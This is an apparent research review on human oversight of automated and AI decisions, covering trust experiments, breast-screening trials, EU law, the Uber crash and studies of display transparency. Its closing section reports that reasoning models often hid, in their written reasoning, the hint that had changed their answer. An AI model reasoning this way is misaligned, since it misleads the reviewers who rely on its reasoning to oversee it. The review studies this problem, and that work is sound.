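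People keep some tasks for reasons unrelated to safety. Respondents rated reading bedtime stories to their child as less harmful to get wrong than scheduling a business meeting, but would hand over less of it (1.8 against 3.0), presumably because they want to do it themselves.

None of the 100 tasks had an average answer closest to full automation. Most people wanted to lead and have AI help. But the survey is from 2019, and AI systems have improved a lot since. If trust in AI's ability matters as much as the survey suggests, people may now answer quite differently.

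### When the machine is known to be better

Lubars and Tan did not tell respondents how well the machine performed. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) did tell participants in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that provides one of six services. The students could assign the service to an algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time or to human experts who succeed 60% of the time. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average.

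Three of the services could cause serious harm (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files). The others had mostly trivial consequences (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). The students chose the experts more often for the serious ones, even though the algorithms' 10-point advantage in success rate matters most there. Filiz and colleagues had expected people to choose more carefully when more was at stake, and they call the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion".

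The six services differ in much more than severity. Someone may reasonably doubt that a self-driving car is better than a chauffeur, even if the instructions say it is, but readily believe that an automated weather forecast is better than a person's. The students also rated the gravity of choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10, not far below criminal case files at 8.7, so it is doubtful that they understood gravity as potential harm.

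To address this problem, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, used a single business decision and changed only the stakes. Half of 150 students read that a failure would slightly reduce the company's profit, and the other half read that it could destroy the company. The success rates were again 70% and 60%, this time for a computer program and a management consultant respectively.

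| Experiment | Chose the human expert, minor consequences | Chose the human expert, grave consequences | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, six services | 29.2% of 72 | 49.3% of 71 | 0.014 |
| 2026, one business decision | 17.3% of 75 | 30.7% of 75 | 0.056 |
| 2026, business students only | 11.5% of 52 | 36.2% of 47 | 0.008 |
| 2026, other students | 30.4% of 23 | 21.4% of 28 | About 0.46 |

The follow-up result falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. Filiz and colleagues emphasize the stronger result among business students, who may find the scenario more familiar. But the last row, calculated from their counts, shows a difference in the opposite direction among the other students. That group is too small to show a real reversal, so the overall difference of 13 points remains the best estimate, with a plausible range from about zero to 27.

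Most students chose the program even with the company's survival at stake, so severity seems to shift the preferences of a minority. In both experiments, people had to choose between a machine alone and an expert alone. Many of the students who chose the expert might have preferred an expert who used the machine, the arrangement Lubars and Tan's respondents liked best.

The evidence that people generally turn away from machines when the stakes rise is fairly weak, because some studies have found otherwise. According to Filiz and colleagues, earlier researchers varied how badly an algorithm's error would affect people and found no effect on attitudes to the algorithm. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, cite a 2024 study in which people trusted AI more for high-risk decisions than for low-risk ones.

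### Behaviour under simulated danger

Students who imagine a company being ruined are in no danger themselves. Researchers can't ethically put participants in real danger, but virtual reality can make them feel some of it. In one experiment, 65 people wearing headsets worked on a virtual platform either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Before walking out on a ramp, they had to diagnose the air around them and apply the right protective coating. If they got it wrong and didn't turn back quickly, the ramp broke and they experienced a fall.

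Some participants had an aid that narrowed down the possible diagnoses. Others had one that gave the diagnosis and the coating to use. Both aids were always right, but the participants knew only that the aids were very reliable and should still be checked.

People who received a full diagnosis checked more of the relevant readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took about 10% longer over each task (42.6 seconds against 38.7). Height made no difference to how much people with the simpler aid checked, probably because they needed the readings to reach a diagnosis at all. The group with the full diagnosis checked less than the other group at both heights, but the gap was smaller at 70 metres, where the danger was greater.

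The participants' stated trust in the aids did not change with height, so a questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour. Their sense of danger also faded over the session, especially at 70 metres. Operators who face the same danger every working day may get used to it much more.

This is some evidence that severity can raise d as well as C, because frightened people check more. The researchers didn't measure d, since the aids never made an error for anyone to catch. They also excluded three people who checked nothing in any trial. Excluding outliers is normal, but an organisation can't exclude such people from its staff, and they are the reviewers it should worry about most.

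Danger had a very different effect in a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided volunteers to a room before artificial smoke filled the corridor outside and set off an alarm. The robot, which a hidden researcher controlled throughout, then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

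In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, some of the 42 volunteers were given reasons to doubt the robot before the emergency. While guiding them to a room, it led some into the wrong room and went round in circles. For others, it stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it was broken. People still followed it in the fire emergency. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the fire, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

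The volunteers may not have believed the fire was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered, including politeness, young people's trust in technology and a belief that following the robot was part of the experiment. The study had no comparison group with the same robot and no smoke, so we can't tell how much the apparent danger contributed. In earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, which suggests that the setting mattered.

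The two experiments are consistent if danger makes people check more when checking is easy and they have time. People on the virtual platform could look up a reading in a few seconds, but people in the smoky corridor could only find out whether the robot was leading them to a better exit by following it. The evacuation also shows that a stated preference for human judgement predicts little about what people do in an emergency, because those who would rather decide for themselves may still follow anything that seems to be leading them to safety.

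### Breast screening: where to use the second reader

Medicine provides much stronger evidence on outcomes. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because a missed cancer can be fatal. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed both radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results.

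The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, so every scan had at least one human reader. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

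Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, reports that two analyses released before the latest results found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected. If double reading means exactly two readings per scan, a 44% reduction leaves an average of 1.12 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in eight still had a second reader.

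Screening could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The interval-cancer rates below come from HealthDay (2026), and the other figures come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

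| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed what it aimed to show, that the new arrangement was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. About 82 women had interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

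The rates also imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 against 262), but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared later. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The 29% increase is therefore a poor measure of how many women benefited, although finding a cancer one round earlier can matter a great deal.

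The result counts against the assumption that a severe risk always requires more human review. A second radiologist prevents harm only on scans where the first one misses something, and the AI directed second readings to the scans where cancer was most likely. The trial introduced this targeting and the marks on the scans together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. It also didn't test AI reading alone, so it doesn't support removing the remaining radiologist.

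### An experiment on who has the final say

Söffker and Shyshova ask whether a less reliable person should be able to overrule a more reliable machine in matters of life and death. In their experiment, people had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. Some worked alone, some checked objects that an AI had already marked ("AI-first"), and some judged first and reconsidered if the AI disagreed ("human-first").

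| Arrangement | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 22.1% |
| AI-first, with the person deciding | About 20% |
| Human-first, with the AI's analysis afterwards | About 30% |
| AI alone | 11.3% |

One table in the paper gives the AI-first and human-first figures the other way round, but the detailed counts support this order.

Söffker and Shyshova conclude that keeping the final decision with a person conflicts with getting the most reliable decision. But their figure for AI alone isn't comparable with the others, because it is 100% minus the AI's mean average precision rather than the share of decisions the AI got right in this experiment. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that combines how many objects they find with how many false alarms they raise.

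The counts for AI-first allow a better comparison, if their labels mean what they seem to. People agreed with the AI on a wrong answer in 295 of 3,390 decisions and changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 496, so the AI must have been wrong in at least 791, or 23%. People also made 386 changes that ended in a wrong answer, some of which may have replaced one wrong answer with another. After their changes, 20% of the answers were wrong, so they improved slightly on this AI. This experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate a conflict between ethics and reliability, though one can arise, as it did when people judged fake hotel reviews less accurately than the AI alone.

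### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, the riskiest category it permits. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) describes the Act's four levels of risk (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable), with stricter rules as the risk rises. High-risk uses include some in biometrics, law enforcement and employment, so the Act covers harm to people's rights as well as physical injury.

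Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems, including the interfaces people use to operate them, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The duty therefore concerns what the overseer can achieve, so just assigning someone to watch may not satisfy it.

The European Union has amended its rules to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

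An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that a machine makes alone from personal data if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. A company can avoid the restriction by giving a person a meaningful part in the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* discusses a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which a person nominally made the final decision but the courts treated the automated score as the decision.

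Neither law specifies how much a person has to be able to change. A regulator can easily check that a company has appointed an overseer, but checking that the oversight works requires knowing how many errors the overseer catches, and few organisations measure that.

### When the overseer cannot correct anything

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the theory of computation to make the objection to nominal oversight more precise. It treats the machine as a program that sometimes sends a query to a person, and classifies setups by what the person's answers can change.

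| Arrangement | What the person can change | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Whether the machine continues or stops | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | The final result, through one answer at the end | The driver picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | Later steps of the work, through repeated answers | The driver and the planner work out the destination, timing and stops together |

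A question helps keep a person in the loop only if different answers can lead to different results. A reviewer who answers twenty questions that the program then ignores is not in the loop. The person's limits also matter. A driver can practically answer twenty yes-or-no questions but not choose from a list of 1,048,576 options, even though both methods can distinguish the same number of routes.

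The paper illustrates the objection with the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber was testing the car with an employee at the wheel, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when a woman crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The employee was looking down, allegedly at a phone |
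| 5.6 seconds | The car detected the woman but then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" in turn |
| 1.5 seconds | The car first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The car warned the employee |
| 0.02 seconds | The employee took the wheel |

In the pooled driving studies, drivers needed 2.25 seconds on average to take over in an urgent situation, so for anyone relying on the warning, the detection rate was zero. A warning at the first detection would have left an average driver more than three seconds to brake or swerve. The inattention mattered too, because an attentive employee might have seen the woman without any warning. But the arrangement depended on a person staying alert with nothing to do, which people do badly.

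Investigators had criticised Uber's safety culture, but criminal and civil liability fell on the employee and not on the company. Critics call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for the system as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* cites four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have enough self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. The power to intervene includes having enough time to do so. If an operator has only two-tenths of a second, more severe consequences increase the blame the operator can face but not their ability to prevent an error. That is why some emergency systems, such as automatic ground collision avoidance, act alone when the pilot does not.

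The paper proposes more involved interaction, arguing that repeated questions show the person how the machine is reaching its result and break one large opaque process into several smaller ones. This is plausible for a credit decision that can take an hour. But the argument comes from the theory of computation, which assumes that questions to a person take no time and does not account for how often people answer well. More questions take more time and give the person more chances to get tired, as the paper acknowledges. More interaction would not have helped the Uber employee, who needed an earlier warning or a car that braked by itself.

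A person who can only stop the machine may still be useful. Someone who can't improve a dosing program's calculation may notice that a dose is absurd and stop it. Whether that is enough depends on whether stopping is safe. An infusion of a non-urgent drug can be paused until a doctor checks it, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

### Accountability as a reason to include someone

The usual argument for requiring a person is accountability, which the loss formula leaves out. Söffker and Shyshova describe the prevailing view that only people can weigh moral considerations, choose freely and therefore bear responsibility. This is why lawyers and soldiers insist on a human decision before a weapon kills. People also want humans to keep making decisions about life and death.

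This argument shows that some person must be responsible, but not that it should be the operator. Söffker and Shyshova point out that people shape an automated decision months earlier, when they choose its criteria, select the training data and adjust the program. The engineers who switched off a safety feature, or the manager who approved a test with one tired employee on board, had time to think and could have chosen differently. An operator who gets a warning too late can't do either, so punishing the operator gives nobody a reason to build a better system.

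Spreading responsibility more widely can make it harder to assign. If a machine decides and a person only approves, what each of them did is fairly clear. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that more involved interaction makes the decision easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign, because each of the person's answers influences the machine's later steps and nobody can tell whether the person or the machine caused the harm. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable. That seems too strong, since good records and a rule fixed in advance about who answers for what could settle legal responsibility even where the cause remains unclear.

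*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* suggests dividing liability for harm from people and machines working closely together as British courts did in some asbestos cases. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused it. The courts made employers pay in proportion to the exposure at each workplace. This approach would at least stop companies from leaving the whole liability with an operator. However, a court can estimate years of exposure to asbestos but has no comparable measure of how much a designer, a data supplier and an operator each contributed to one wrong decision.

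A company can also provide accountability after the decision. Someone refused a loan can ask a person to reconsider the decision, and that person has more time than the original reviewer and can learn facts that the machine didn't have. This works well when the company can reverse the decision and compensate the applicant for the delay. When the harm would be irreversible, the company needs an overseer who can catch the error beforehand, or a machine safe enough to run without one.

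## Transparency: what users need to see, and what it does to their reliance

A person with enough time and authority to correct a machine also needs to be able to tell when it is wrong. Transparency is supposed to help by making the machine's workings visible, although engineers sometimes use the word in nearly the opposite sense. As van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) explain in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, engineers may call a remote-controlled robot transparent if its operator hardly notices it and feels present at the remote site.

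The evidence is much stronger that transparency lowers f, the share of correct decisions a person overrides, than that it raises d, the share of wrong decisions a person catches.

### The three levels

Most recent experiments use the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness.

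In the task used in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), a program recommends which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. The best choice depends on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle, each of which has a weight. A map shows the hazards along both routes and how much each one matters.

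Suppose travel time has a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 would take 30 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 38, but a thunderstorm on vehicle 1's route adds 14 minutes. The program wrongly adds only 4, so it recommends vehicle 1.

| Level | What the user sees | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal and proposed action | Send vehicle 1; travel time counts most |
| 2 | The reasoning behind it | Vehicle 1 is better on travel time |
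| 3 | The predicted outcome, and how uncertain it is | Vehicle 1 arrives in 34 minutes: 30, plus 4 for the thunderstorm |

With level 1 alone, the user has to work out the whole problem from the map. With level 2, the user only has to check the travel time. With level 3, the user can compare the program's figure of 4 minutes with the 14 minutes on the map and spot the mistake.

This works only because the map is right. If the map and the program shared a faulty source, both would show 4 minutes.

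Researchers also disagree about what belongs at each level of transparency. Gegoff and colleagues count the thunderstorm adjustment as level 3, although it could equally be part of the reasoning. Others treat a statement of the system's confidence as the highest level, or as separate from the levels. Two studies of "high transparency" may therefore have shown people quite different information.

### Better judgement or more agreement

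Extra information can help people recognise wrong advice, which raises d. But people may find advice more convincing simply because it comes with reasons. If they then accept more advice, whether right or wrong, f falls, and so does d. Reading the information also takes time.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether reviewers are judging a program's advice better or just accepting more of it. If a program is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer accepts 80% of the correct advice and rejects 70% of the wrong advice, the reviewer's decisions are right 79% of the time. A reviewer who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time but catch no errors.

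Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two effects:

sensitivity = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(share of correct advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Higher sensitivity means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative bias means the person leans towards agreeing.

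Someone who accepts 84% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice has a sensitivity of 2 and no bias. Someone who accepts 93% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice has about the same sensitivity but a bias of −0.5. The second person judges advice about as well as the first but accepts it more readily.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and kept 17 studies out of 1,714 search results. They grouped these by what the person had to do:

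| The person's role | Number of studies | General pattern with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | More correct decisions without more workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload |
| Only watching | 6 | No clear pattern |

Nine of the studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement, others found no effect, and none found a decline. Only two studies found that mental workload increased. In one of these, a robot's explanations came as longer text messages, and the researchers attributed the increase to the extra reading.

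Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results of the 17 studies because the studies reported their statistics too unevenly, so the review shows the direction of the effects but not their size. The participants in 12 of the studies were students or others with no expertise in the work.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which greater transparency made people and automation together much more accurate and moderately faster. Greater transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

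Greater dependence is good if the machine is usually better than the person, but it could also explain part of the gain in accuracy. If transparency also helps people judge the machine's advice, they should reject more of it when it is wrong. They did in three of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, but a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia, using the vehicle task, has mostly not found this.

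### Transparency and reliability

Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people, mostly students, 120 missions each. A basic display showed which vehicle the program rated better on each quality, and the program's final scores. A fuller display also showed how the program reached those scores, including its adjustment for each hazard. The program was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions, and each participant used one display at one level of reliability.

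Participants with the fuller display handled correct advice better (94% against 88%) and made correct decisions faster (13.5 seconds against 18). The test was strict because they also had to judge whether the information behind the advice was accurate. The program could get a figure wrong and still recommend the right vehicle.

With the basic display, people handled correct advice less well when the program was less reliable, but this difference disappeared with the fuller display. Apparently, people who could see how the program had reached a recommendation could accept it on its merits, even when the program had often been wrong.

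The fuller display didn't help people catch wrong advice from the more reliable program. People with the fuller display rejected 65% of it, and people with the basic display rejected 67%. When the program was less reliable, people with the fuller display rejected 76% of its wrong advice. This fits the general finding that people check a machine less when it is usually right, and suggests that a fuller display doesn't prevent this.

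The evidence for that last point is fairly weak. The more reliable program made errors on only about 12 missions per person, and not all of these led to wrong advice. The effect of reliability also did not differ significantly between the two displays.

### More discrimination, but no more errors caught

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured sensitivity and bias directly in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Each of 131 students completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one. The program was right 75% of the time.

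| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The students became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also readier to agree. They accepted 91% of correct advice and 27% of wrong advice. If they had only become readier to agree, accepting that much correct advice would have meant accepting about 37% of wrong advice. With the same improvement in judgement but no greater readiness to agree, they would have accepted about 23% of wrong advice. The two effects almost cancelled out for wrong advice, so d barely changed.

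Decisions were still more accurate with the full display, at about 87% correct, than with the sparse one, at about 83%. The program alone was right 75% of the time. The students had been right about 83% of the time without any help in their practice missions. They would probably have improved with more practice, so the program's real benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest.

The loss formula shows how a lower f alone can justify including a person. With the illustrative values used earlier, including an error rate of 2%, these would be the results per decision:

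| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from errors that the reviewer prevents | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Loss from wrong overrides and review | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| Net effect of including the reviewer | 2.3 worse | 2.8 better |

The reviewer becomes worth including, despite catching almost the same errors as before. People might check a real program less if it were wrong only 2% of the time, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of its effect.

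This kind of benefit is worth much less if a wrong override does little harm but an uncaught error kills someone. An organisation that buys a more transparent system to catch dangerous errors needs evidence about d, which a general improvement in accuracy doesn't provide.

### How well the result holds up

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments in which the benefit was less clear. In the experiment with 73 students, the full display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% but did not improve sensitivity. Bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, so the students had apparently just become more willing to agree.

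The researchers had mixed missions with sparse and full displays, which may have stopped participants from developing a routine for reading the full one. In a second experiment, with 88 other students, they kept the displays in separate blocks of 50 missions. Sensitivity was higher with the full display in the last block but not in the first. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that people need practice before they can use the extra information.

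When the researchers pooled all six of their experiments with this task, the fuller displays on average improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions and made the work feel easier. People accepted more correct advice and leaned further towards agreeing with the advice, but they did not reject significantly more wrong advice.

This average is more convincing than any one of the experiments, and it includes the disappointing ones. However, it comes from one research group using one task, and most of the participants were students. It also doesn't explain why some earlier studies found that people also caught more errors.

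### Displaying confidence

A system can also show how likely it is to be right, which takes much less time to read than an explanation. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They knew these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively.

The students used the confidence labels, rejecting 74% of the wrong advice labelled with lower confidence but only 64% of the wrong advice labelled with higher confidence. They also accepted less of the correct advice when confidence was lower (87% against 91%). The labels changed how willing they were to agree but did not make them better at judging a particular recommendation. Overall, they were right about as often as the students who saw no labels.

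The labels could also be used to decide which recommendations a person reviews. When the program was only somewhat confident, the students raised accuracy from 60% to about 82%. When it was highly confident, they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted all of those recommendations. An organisation that sent only the less certain recommendations to a reviewer would have got about the same accuracy with half as many reviews. But it would have let through all the program's high-confidence errors, which might be unacceptable if those errors were severe.

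That approach depends on accurate confidence ratings. Pharmer and colleagues tested ratings shown as percentages in a simulation where 56 students had to steer a ship to avoid a collision. An aid recommended a direction, and half of the students also saw its confidence percentage.

| Difficulty of the situation | Turn recommendations that were right | Displayed confidence | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
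| Low | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

The percentages did not significantly affect how often students followed the advice or how far they stayed from the other ship. This isn't surprising, because the display showed a 41-point difference in accuracy as a difference of at most 15 points. The last column averages both groups, so even students who saw no percentages followed the advice less in harder situations. They may have noticed that the aid made more mistakes there.

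The experiment therefore shows that adding a plausible-looking percentage to every recommendation can fail to help anyone, but it doesn't show that confidence ratings are useless.

### Explanations that add too little

People working with an aid did worse than the aid alone in an experiment by Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. Participants moved their own ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was hunting it or shadowing it at a distance. Each move provided more evidence, and they could stop whenever they felt sure.

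After the first five moves, the aid began highlighting the most suspicious ship. Half of the participants also saw the reason for the highlight, for example, that the ship had shadowed theirs on 13 of the last 15 moves.

Participants were right 75% of the time with the aid, compared with 87% for the aid alone. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they also had to say whether the ship was hunting or shadowing. They got this right in 93% of the cases where they had found the ship, so they must have found it about 81% of the time, which is still below the 87% they would have reached by always accepting the highlighted ship.

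Participants were about as accurate with the explanations as without them, and took about as many moves. They followed wrong advice 74% of the time with explanations and 68% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, they said they trusted the aid more when it gave explanations.

They also seem to have read the explanations, at least at first, since they paused for 2.3 seconds on the move when an explanation first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that remembering how six ships had moved left people little capacity for anything else. Another is that the explanation mostly described behaviour they could recognise for themselves once the aid had pointed out the ship.

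In another ship experiment, 72 students had more need of the explanation they got. Under the collision rules in the exercise, a ship should normally pass behind the other vessel, which usually means turning right. An earlier version of the aid had ignored these rules, and people often rejected its advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues changed the aid to take the rules into account and told participants about the change before they began.

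| | Earlier version | Version that used and mentioned the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice to turn left | 48% | 61% |
| Followed wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

People followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, which suggests that they judged the advice better and didn't just agree with it more often. Before the instructions changed, participants could reasonably have taken advice to break a rule as a sign that the program didn't account for the rule. The new instructions removed that misunderstanding without adding anything to read during the task.

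However, Pharmer and colleagues changed the program as well as the explanation, and compared their participants with those of an earlier study. Each participant also faced only four wrong recommendations. The result is a reason to test explanations that address known misunderstandings, but it can't show how much this explanation contributed.

### Nuclear control rooms

Students who have just learned a task may use a display differently from professionals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reported three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. These are separate from the later experiment behind the dispute over degree of automation.

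Two of the experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protective systems. The new displays showed this automatic activity next to the equipment it affected. With these displays, the crews responded faster to upsets, noticed more problems, achieved more of their goals and reported less workload. One of these experiments also tested spoken messages, and the crews reported better situation awareness when the messages gave both an equipment failure and the reason for it.

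In the remaining experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's start-up procedures. Separate screens showed which step the agent was on, what it had done and what it would do next. The screens did not improve situation awareness, workload or the achievement of goals. Crews with the screens noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less information.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. If so, the extra information reduced d for reasons unrelated to trust.

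Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying transparency to automation that carries out whole procedures. The advice seems sensible, but the kind of automation may not explain the results, because the successful displays also put the information next to the equipment, while the unsuccessful ones put it on separate screens. Testing the same agent with its activity shown on the main plant display would help show which difference mattered.

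### Letting the user decide how much to see

If too much information distracts people, they could ask for more detail only when they need it. The 2025 vehicle experiments tested this by letting students choose the sparse or full display for each mission. The researchers expected people to pay more attention to information they had asked for.

Students chose the full display on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it was free and appeared immediately. In the experiment that asked for difficulty ratings, they chose it more often for missions they expected to be hard. But they chose it only slightly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% against 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). This is another sign that higher stakes don't reliably make people check more.

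Having the choice made students no more accurate than having either display all the time. It's hard to tell whether they chose badly, because they asked for the full display mainly on the harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it.

### Adjusting transparency to trust and workload

The machine could instead adjust how much it shows. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) designed a controller that estimates how much a user trusts the system and how busy the user is, then adjusts the display accordingly. In their experiment, people searched 15 buildings as fast as possible, with advice from a robot that had surveyed each one.

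Before entering, participants chose between light armour, which made the search take 3 seconds, and heavy armour, which made it take 7. Anyone in light armour who met a gunman lost another 20 seconds, so heavy armour was faster on average if the chance of a gunman was above 20%. The simplest display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation, and a fuller one added a bar showing the level of danger.

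The controller cannot observe trust and workload directly, so it has to infer them. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the system's state is hidden and each new state depends only on the previous state and the latest action.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust, low or high; workload, low or high |
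| Inputs that affect the states | Whether the robot reports a gunman; whether its last advice was right; low, medium or high transparency |
| Observations | Whether the person follows the advice; how long the person takes |
| What the controller can set | Transparency |
| What it optimises | A measure of performance that suits the task |

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose people with high trust follow the advice 95% of the time, people with low trust follow it 40% of the time, and the controller starts by assigning each state a probability of 50%. If the user follows the advice, the probability of high trust rises to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.2), or about 70%. If the user rejects it, the probability falls to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.3), or about 8%. The controller then chooses the display with the best expected result, given each display's likely effect on the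 user's trust and workload.

Akash and colleagues compared three versions of the controller with an aid that did not adapt. They concluded that updating transparency in this way can optimise how well the person and machine perform together.

A weakness of this method is that it assumes trust affects only whether people follow advice and workload affects only how long they take. Pharmer and colleagues found that trust explained only about 20% of the variation in how often people followed their aid. Someone may reject advice because they have found an error in it, or respond slowly because they are checking carefully. A controller that classified careful checking as overload might remove the information the person was using.

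What a controller encourages also depends on its objective. A controller that minimises search time will encourage agreement whenever agreement is faster on average. An organisation that cares most about uncaught errors has to penalise them in the objective, or the controller may make its staff more efficient but less careful.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain any answer fluently. Someone using the vehicle program could compare its figures with a map, but someone who asks a language model a factual question may have nothing to check the explanation against.

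*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check sources, and they can see a contradiction even if they don't know the answer.

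The length of an explanation can also mislead people. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more likely to be right.

An explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in only 39%.

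A reviewer who read the rest of that reasoning would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no sign of what had actually decided it. This is worse than the errors in the vehicle experiments, where the display accurately showed the program's mistaken calculation.

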